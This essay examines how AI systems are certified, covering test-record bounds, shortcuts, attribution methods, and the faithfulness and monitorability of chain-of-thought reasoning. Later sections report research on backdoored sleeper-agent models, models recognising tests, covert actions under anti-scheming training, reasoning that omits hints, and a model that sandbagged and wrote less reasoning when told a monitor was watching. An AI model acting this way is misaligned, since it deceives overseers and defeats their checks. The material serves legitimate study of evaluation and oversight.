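### When the check is incomplete

Programming tasks usually come with tests, which are quick to run but cover only part of what a user wants. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI coding, models must fix real bugs in open-source projects, and the project's tests are run on the result. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured much. Many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that the task description didn't mention. Models had also seen some of the problems during training.

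These two faults have different consequences. A test that rejects good work produces a wrong result for a single output. A memorized solution may still be a good repair, and the project's maintainer can accept it regardless of whether the model memorized it or worked it out. But it is almost no evidence of how the model will do on next month's bugs. The cause of an output can therefore matter a great deal for certifying the system even when it is irrelevant to accepting that output. In this case, the examiner can avoid the question of cause by writing new problems.

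Much office work can't be checked by running tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, which is one reason high scores can overstate what models do at work. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, graded models by hand on its own tasks against the standard it expects of its staff. In the October round, Hong and colleagues gave the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an average of 65%. In the November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the staff standard on any task. The six included the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

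Epoch's graders didn't need a causal explanation either, but they did need time and enough skill to have done the task themselves. An organisation hopes to save that skilled labour by using AI. The models in the November round rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to hand the grading to another model.

### What a clean test record proves

Certifying a system means making a claim about cases nobody has checked yet. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of cases. An examiner tests it on n cases, drawn independently from the kind it will meet in use, and finds no failures. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner can now ask how high p could be before a clean record becomes a surprise, taking "surprise" to mean a chance of 5%:

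(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an examiner can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. A system that failed in exactly 1 case in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is 0.0497). The 95% means that this method sets the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this particular system is safe.

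The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so the bound holds equally for a one-line formula and for a network nobody can interpret. This is the best argument for certifying by test records, but the bound still allows many errors when a system makes many decisions. A lender that makes a million decisions a year could pass all 3,000 tests and still make up to 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630.

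The bound on the failure rate also depends on the examiner noticing failures. If the check catches only half of them, 3,000 tests with no observed failures support a bound of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 cases are 100 questions reworded thirty times each, and the system always treats the rewordings of a question alike, the examiner effectively has 100 tests and a bound of 3 in 100.

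### Distribution shift

The bound applies only to cases like those in the test. The cases a model handles in use may differ from the ones it was tested on, which is called distribution shift. This difference can't be detected from a clean test record.

Suppose, generously, that the lender's model got 3,000 test files right, and that all of them came from unflagged postcodes. Now compare it with a second model that has no postcode term:

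s = I − D − 1

For anyone with P = 0, the product P×D is 0, so the two models give the same score. They agree on all 3,000 files and would agree on any number of further files with P = 0. The test record therefore fits both models equally well, even though the lender's model gives the applicant with the flagged postcode a score of −1 and refuses her, while the other model gives her a score of 1 and approves her.

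Suppose the lender then expands, and people with debts in flagged postcodes come to make up a tenth of its applicants. If its model wrongly refuses half of them, the overall failure rate is at least 5%, fifty times the bound. The examiner calculated the bound correctly, but for a different set of people.

An examiner who is allowed to choose the inputs can learn more from the outputs alone, without seeing the formula. Submitting a test file twice, with only the flag changed, would reveal the difference if the applicant has debts and a score near zero. But the examiner has to think of that test, which is much harder when the model has three thousand inputs than when it has three.

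### The pneumonia model

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the test data for a reason that won't hold when the model is used. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model, a set of readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

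Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. If a hospital had sent them home because a model had learned this pattern, they would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive.

An invented example shows why testing on more records wouldn't help. Suppose 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Without that care, 20% of the asthma patients would die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients matches the death rate in past records, including records it has never seen from other hospitals with the same policy. But if doctors withhold intensive care because of that prediction, the death rate rises to 20%, four times what the model predicted.

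The project's most accurate model was a neural network. The researchers chose a simpler model because the network had learned from the same data and might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It had the same flaw in how it treated asthma, but doctors could see this on a graph and remove it.

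This is good evidence for looking at what a model relies on before certifying it, but the researchers also needed to know how hospitals treat asthma patients, which they could not have learned from any analysis of the model. Anyone could also have noticed the problem without reading the rules, by comparing the predicted risks of patients with and without asthma. But with a readable model, doctors could go through everything it used, including effects they would never have thought to test.

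### Models that behave differently in tests

In the loan and pneumonia examples, the gaps in the tests were accidental. A model can also contain a behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester doesn't know about. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made some of them better at recognising the exact trigger, so they looked safer on prompts without it.

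*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues to argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deception. Hubinger's experiment shows that a model can pass any number of tests that lack the trigger for a deceptive behaviour. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour, because the researchers put it there deliberately. Blind audits have since been used to test whether access to a model's internals reveals it.

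A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each without a planted trigger. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Several generations of stronger models have appeared since, and there is little reason to expect them to be worse at this.

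Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that this can happen. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered the models' written reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

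Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Then only 300 of the 3,000 tests provide information about its behaviour in use, and the 3/n bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, the tests give no bound. The examiner usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognises.

### Remedies that need no explanation of the model

Testers can narrow these gaps in several ways without finding out how a model works. One is external validation, which tests the model on data from a source its developers had no part in choosing. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American sources and tested it at a third. Its score on the scale just described fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was about thirty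 times as common in one training source as in the other, so recognising the hospital would have helped the network predict pneumonia. The researchers could see the drop in the score from outputs alone, but they needed further experiments to find the likely reason.

Wong and colleagues (2021) did a similar check of Epic's sepsis model, which relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. They tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. But external validation would not have exposed the asthma pattern if the other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care.

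A randomised trial could have exposed the pneumonia model's mistake, because a trial measures what happens when people act on a model. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.0 in the other group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. No explanation of the AI system could replace that result. But a trial is slow, and its result applies to one version of a system in one setting. A trial of the pneumonia model would also have had to let patients with asthma go without intensive care to find the mistake.

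Monitoring continues the test on real cases after release, so it deals with the problem of models that recognise tests. If a system fails on 5% of new cases, the earlier formula puts the chance of seeing no failure in 60 checks at 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5%. Sixty checks will probably reveal the problem, but by then it will have affected about three people. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the monitor needs about 3,000 checks, which is too late if a single failure would be disastrous.

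Monitoring also requires someone to find out eventually whether the model was right, and the lender never finds this out for the applicants it refuses. It could approve a small random share of them and see whether they repay. This costs money, but it is the only direct way to measure wrongful refusals.

The last remedy is to detect unusual inputs and send them to a person. If the 3,000 test files contained no flagged postcodes, a simple rule could stop the model from deciding any case with P = 1. The rule is harder to write when only the combination of inputs is new. Suppose the tests included people in flagged postcodes without debts and people in other postcodes with debts, but nobody with both. A detector that checked one input at a time would let the refused applicant's file through, because every value in it had appeared in the tests.

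Detectors for images can fail in less obvious ways. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than photographs like those they were trained on. No detector of unusual inputs would have helped with the pneumonia model, because patients with asthma were common in its records and their treatment, which was about to change, wasn't one of its inputs.

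## Tests of methods that explain a decision by its inputs

Changing one input and resubmitting the file helps an examiner only if they think of the right input. Researchers have built methods that try many changes automatically and report which inputs mattered. Most are forms of feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its share in the output. Others produce a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The lender's formula is short enough that a reader can work out by hand what each method would report about the refusal.

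### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain an applicant's score, we choose a baseline set of input values to compare the applicant with, then divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score among the inputs.

The baseline is someone with the same income as the applicant, debts of 10,000 euros and an unflagged postcode (I = 4, D = 1, P = 0). This person scores 2 and the applicant scores −1, so the difference to divide among the inputs is −3 points. We change the baseline's inputs to the applicant's one at a time and record how much the score changes. If debt changes first, the score falls from 2 to 1, and the flag then lowers it from 1 to −1. If the flag changes first, it lowers the score by one point, and the debt then lowers it by two. An input's Shapley value is its average effect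 on the score over all possible orders.

| Order of changes | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −1 | −2 |
| Postcode first | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A second baseline has the same income and debt as the first but a flagged postcode (I = 4, D = 1, P = 1), and it scores 1. Only its debt differs from the applicant's, so debt receives −2 and the postcode receives 0. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people. A lender that wanted to keep the flag out of its refusal letters could choose the second baseline without reporting anything false.

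Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so SHAP, the usual software for this, has to estimate the values in large models. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version that treats random subsets of the inputs as missing and fills them in from a set of background cases. These cases replace the single baseline, and somebody has to choose them too.

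### LIME, saliency maps and counterfactual search

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case. It generates variations of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the files closest to hers more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

In the lender's formula, each 10,000 euros of debt subtracts two points in a flagged postcode and one point elsewhere. Suppose LIME varies debt and postcode independently. If half of the files it counts have the flag, the fitted sum will subtract 1.5 points for each 10,000 euros of debt, and if nine in ten have it, 1.9 points. The answer depends on how wide a neighbourhood LIME uses. It can also change between runs, because LIME varies the inputs at random. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing explanations in working systems, considers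 such an answer indefensible when a compliance officer has to account for a refused loan.

Saliency maps are mostly used for images. They show how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, which is the slope, or gradient, of the output with respect to that pixel. For the applicant, the slopes of the lender's formula are 1 for income, −2 for debt and −2 for postcode, although a postcode is either flagged or not and so can't change slightly. A slope can also be zero where the output has levelled off, even if that input brought the output to that level. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case being explained. From the first baseline above, the slopes for debt and postcode both go from −1 to −2, so each again receives −1.5.

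Counterfactual search looks for similar files that get a different decision. For the applicant, it could return any of three single changes: an income above 50,000 euros, debts below 15,000 euros, or an unflagged postcode. Many combinations of smaller changes would also work, so the search needs a rule for choosing among them. *GradCFA* (2026) scores counterfactuals by whether they change the decision, how far the values move, how few inputs change, whether the case is plausible, and how varied the suggestions are. No formula can determine whether earning another 10,000 euros is a smaller change than moving house. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines the two kinds of explanation by choosing a counterfactual, then dividing the difference in score among the inputs that changed.

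### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

If a saliency map explains how a trained network recognises a bird, the map should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by randomising the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrawing the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

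The Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had become random, but whether a pixel counted for or against the bird was no longer related to the original map. Someone looking at the picture would probably have missed this change.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures. Many saliency maps may look convincing simply because they trace the object.

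Passing these tests doesn't prove much, since a map can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong cause. The result also depends partly on how the random weights are drawn, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). A more demanding test is to try a method on a model whose workings are known, as *XAI-Units* (2025) does with hand-built models. Every attribution method it tested did well on simple weighted sums, but LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, tended to do worse on strongly non-linear models, which people most need help understanding.

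### Methods that disagree about the same decision

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

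The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. For a network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven inputs in largely opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both divided the image into the same large patches. Their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation across pixels between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was 0.001.

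When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, the practitioners had no good way to decide which method was right. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that they often disagree because they compute different quantities. It recommends checking that the methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way and use the same baseline before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement. The two Shapley calculations for the applicant would fail that check because their baselines differ.

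Some variation is harder to excuse. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which encoding the inputs differently, for example by grouping ages into bands, changed SHAP's results even though the trained classifier stayed the same. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP much less stable than DeepLIFT, another attribution method, and so left both out of the explanations it combined.

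LIME explains a text model's decision by deleting words from the input and running the model on what remains, which is often not a sentence anyone would write. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations instead, and it beats LIME by 34% to 135% on three benchmarks. These benchmarks score a method by how well it picks out the words that people marked as important, so they measure plausibility. If a model relied on a word that no person had marked, a faithful explanation would lose points for including it.

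### Looking for an unknown shortcut

The pneumonia researchers would have benefited most from a method that exposed the asthma pattern before anyone suspected it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can do this. They planted shortcuts in training images, for example by adding a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They confirmed that the network relied on the tag by adding it to other X-rays, which made the network switch to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

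The researchers compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where scores of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the X-ray network that relied on the tag, but also between 0.46 and 0.61 on a network that did not use it. In the same test with dog breeds, the plain gradient map scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. An examiner who took a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would raise many false alarms. All the methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, which has no obvious place to highlight.

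The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions of a classifier with a planted shortcut gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but had no warning about shortcuts, gave it a median of 3, which is lower but not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with only one explanation method, which tests whether a concept chosen in advance, such as a striped pattern, affects the prediction.

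*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts. Like the 2022 experiments, it compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' scores are partly consistent with this view, because three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two X-ray networks even on images without the tag. But an examiner who has to certify one model has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

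All of this assumes the developer is honest. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that discriminates on real cases while LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. So an examiner should not accept these explanations as the main evidence from a lender that has a reason to hide something.

### Two impossibility results

Better software would fix only some of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. The theorem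 assumes that the model belongs to a sufficiently flexible family, such as neural networks.

A model with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose a score depends only on income, the baseline income is 30,000 euros, and an applicant with 40,000 euros scores one point above the baseline. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole +1 to income, the only input. Two different models could fit these facts. In one, the score rises steadily with income. In the other, it rises by two points up to 35,000 euros, then falls by one point by 40,000 and keeps falling. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Anyone who sees only the +1 has to give the same answer for both models about whether a raise would help, and will be wrong about one of them.

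If the model were known to be linear, dividing the attribution by the difference in income would give the slope, and the problem would disappear. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. Here, one could resubmit the file with a slightly higher income. The theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but it doesn't show that they do so on most models. A bank may well have good reason to believe that its score never falls as income rises.

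Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, on rankings of inputs when a model is retrained. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, as income and the debt-to-income ratio often do. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other. No ranking can be faithful to both models, stay the same after retraining, and still place one of the two inputs above the other. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

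The proposed remedy is to average SHAP results over at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie when two inputs can't be separated, which brings reversals below 1%. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what such models generally rely on. But one particular model refused the applicant. If that model relied on income, income is the right answer for her, even if the next version relies on something else. For an examiner, though, a certificate that describes what this year's model relies on may be wrong after the next retraining.

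### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions should use readable models instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises Rudin's case that such explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and give no formal guarantee of accountability. Another reason to favour readable models is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some cases, because otherwise the lender could use the explanation as its model.

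Readable and opaque models often differ little in accuracy on data that come as a table of named columns, although London, in defending opaque systems, assumed that readable ones are less accurate. One readable type, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each input and a surface for some pairs of inputs, all of which people can inspect as plots. The lender's formula would appear as a line for income, a line for debt, and a surface for debt and postcode together. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared such a model with opaque ones for predicting heart disease. The readable model scored 0.8430, and four opaque models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The readable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the top-scoring opaque model took about 19 minutes.

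*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were slightly more accurate, and a public policy study that found no direct trade-off. Making models readable can also require more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, and the ones designed to keep models very small took significantly longer to train.

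A model that counts as readable may still be too complicated to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the surfaces for pairs of inputs often have so many irregular bumps that nobody can compare them with what experts know. Koike replaced each surface with a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the simplified models were about as accurate as standard models with only single-input curves, and close to those with unrestricted surfaces. So a lender that wants a model its staff can check may have to give up a little accuracy.

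Rudin's advice is much harder to follow when the system has to read or write ordinary language because, as Leonelli observes, nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. He suggests that a language model could extract the facts from the documents, and a Bayesian network, a readable chart of how probabilities depend on one another, could reason from them. He admits that turning text into the network's variables is still unsolved. If the language model misread an applicant's payslip, the chart would show which income figure was used, but not why the language model misread it.

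### Which causal claims the methods support

Counterfactual explanations are causal claims about how changing the input would change the model's output in a single case. Anyone who can submit inputs to the model can verify them, as long as it always gives the same output for the same input. A Shapley value is weaker evidence because it combines the effects of several input changes into one number that depends on the chosen baseline.

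None of these numbers reveals the rule that the model follows. Consider a second lender with this formula:

s = I − 1.5D − 1.5P − 0.5

The second formula gives the applicant −1 and the first baseline 2, as the original does, and its Shapley values are also −1.5 for debt and −1.5 for postcode. But the two formulas disagree about a person in a flagged postcode with no debts and an income of 18,000 euros. The original gives 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which means approval, and the second gives 1.8 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.2, which means refusal.

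Barez and colleagues similarly describe attribution as a way to find out which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. They suggest then intervening on the inputs it identifies. For the two lenders, this takes only four files, with and without the flag at debts of zero and 20,000 euros. In the original formula, the flag subtracts nothing at zero debt and two points at 20,000 euros, while in the second it subtracts 1.5 points at both. Testing every combination of thirty yes-or-no inputs would take more than a billion files, so attribution can still be useful for choosing which combinations to test.

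Claims about the world outside the model need other evidence. Suppose one branch of the bank overstates every income by 5,000 euros, and the model learns to correct for this. The branch will then receive a negative attribution, which is accurate because the branch does lower the score, even though its customers repay as well as anyone else's.

Advice to the applicant has a similar weakness. She could sell her car and reduce her debts to 14,000 euros, which would raise her score to 0.2. But if she needs the car for work and selling it lowers her income by 3,000 euros, she will score −0.1 and be refused again. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) accounts for such effects between inputs, and on artificial data it matched the true effects better than the methods it was compared with. However, a user must first specify how the inputs affect each other, and the lender's records don't include the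 fact that this applicant drives to work.

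## Tests of the reasons that language models state

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads the applicant's file, writes several paragraphs of reasoning (a chain of thought) and then refuses her. The chain of thought looks like the causal explanation that attribution methods struggle to provide, because it is in plain English and the decision seems to follow from it.

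Many researchers take a model's stated reasoning at face value. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. About 22% of the papers treated the chain of thought as an account of a model's computation and based a central claim on it. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each one from all the text before it. If it writes that a triangle's longest side is 13 and then uses that number to add up the perimeter, the written 13 is one of the causes of the answer. But the answer may also be determined before the model writes anything, in which case the written reasoning may be just the sort of text that usually comes before such an answer.

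Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning by editing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answers varied a lot between tasks. Some chains only partly reflect how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for a triangle's longest side, then calculates the perimeter with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so part of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

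### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

In the usual test of a stated reason, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. For the lender, researchers would add the postcode flag to a file that the model had approved. If the model now refuses the loan and writes only about debt, its reasoning has left out a cause of the decision.

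A model whose answers vary from run to run can also switch answers by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, therefore run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. They use some of the runs to select questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and the rest to measure whether the reasoning reveals it.

In the original test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the position and argued for whichever answer the model had picked.

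*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six types of hint on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

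Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model acting as judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to the size of the model. It also depended on the hint:

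| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend partly on how the test is run and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. The scoring method matters even more for the professor hint, where a second method that began with a keyword search put acknowledgment at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A keyword search would count a sentence like "The professor says B, but let me work it out", even though the model has not admitted that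 the professor changed its answer.

The text a customer sees may reveal much less than the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Brevity may explain some of this gap, since the prompt only asked the model to select an answer. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the gap depends on the hint. Models mentioned the grader hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 56.2% of cases, compared with 38.7% for the professor hint. If the lender keeps the reasoning and sends the applicant only the final answer, she may have no way to learn about the postcode, even when the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

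### Incomplete or unfaithful

An explanation can leave out a cause without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test fails to distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. The test flagged at least 80% of the chains of thought from their three small models. They then replaced each flagged text with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the original text had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. A hint can also affect the answer through the text. For example, a flagged postcode might lead the model to write more harshly about the applicant's debts, and those sentences might then lead to the refusal.

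Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the stated reasoning is incomplete, because a model that was misreporting its reasons wouldn't improve with more attempts. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its texts would also reach 89% in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and an overseer normally reads only one text. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a data tag or a visual mark.

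The distinction between incomplete and false accounts is sound, and it means that an omission doesn't always make an account false. But an incomplete account doesn't help the applicant much if the cause it omits is her postcode.

### Monitoring without a complete account

An overseer may not need to know every cause of a model's behaviour to catch it cheating on a task. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows that fact can still follow the working. Guan and colleagues call a model monitorable if a human or machine reader can predict the behaviour that matters from what the model writes.

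*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this. Models often reason in text even when they don't have to, and on hard tasks they have to. A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can only move up the stack. To use a result from the top layer in the bottom one, the model has to write it as a token and read it back. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a calculation with 300 steps in a row has to go through the text at least twice.

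Korbak and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. The model has to write down some of its reasoning, but the incriminating part may be short enough to do without writing it down. A model could also use words in ways people can't understand, although current models mostly write as people do. Some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested the idea in three ways. Some tests changed something in the task, as the hint test does, and asked a monitor why the model's behaviour changed. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions and asked the monitor which one the model had followed. The rest asked the monitor to predict a measurable fact about the output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the reasoning than when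 they saw only actions and answers. They did badly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduced the score used in these tests. It multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

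The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports worse results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Researchers told the model to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only its reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, it wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no reasoning text. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught every successful attack, so the overseer did not need the stated reasons in this test.

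Checking a model's actions helps less when the model does badly on purpose, because a deliberate mistake looks like any other. On questions about dangerous knowledge, researchers told Astra to underperform, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the whole exchange, caught close to none from either model. In both tests researchers told the model to misbehave, so the results show what Astra can do but not how often it would do so without being told to.

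### Which training choices help or hurt

Pressure to write less is one of the clearest threats to monitoring models through their stated reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. A judge rated how understandable the reasoning was and how much of the necessary reasoning it included. The average score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

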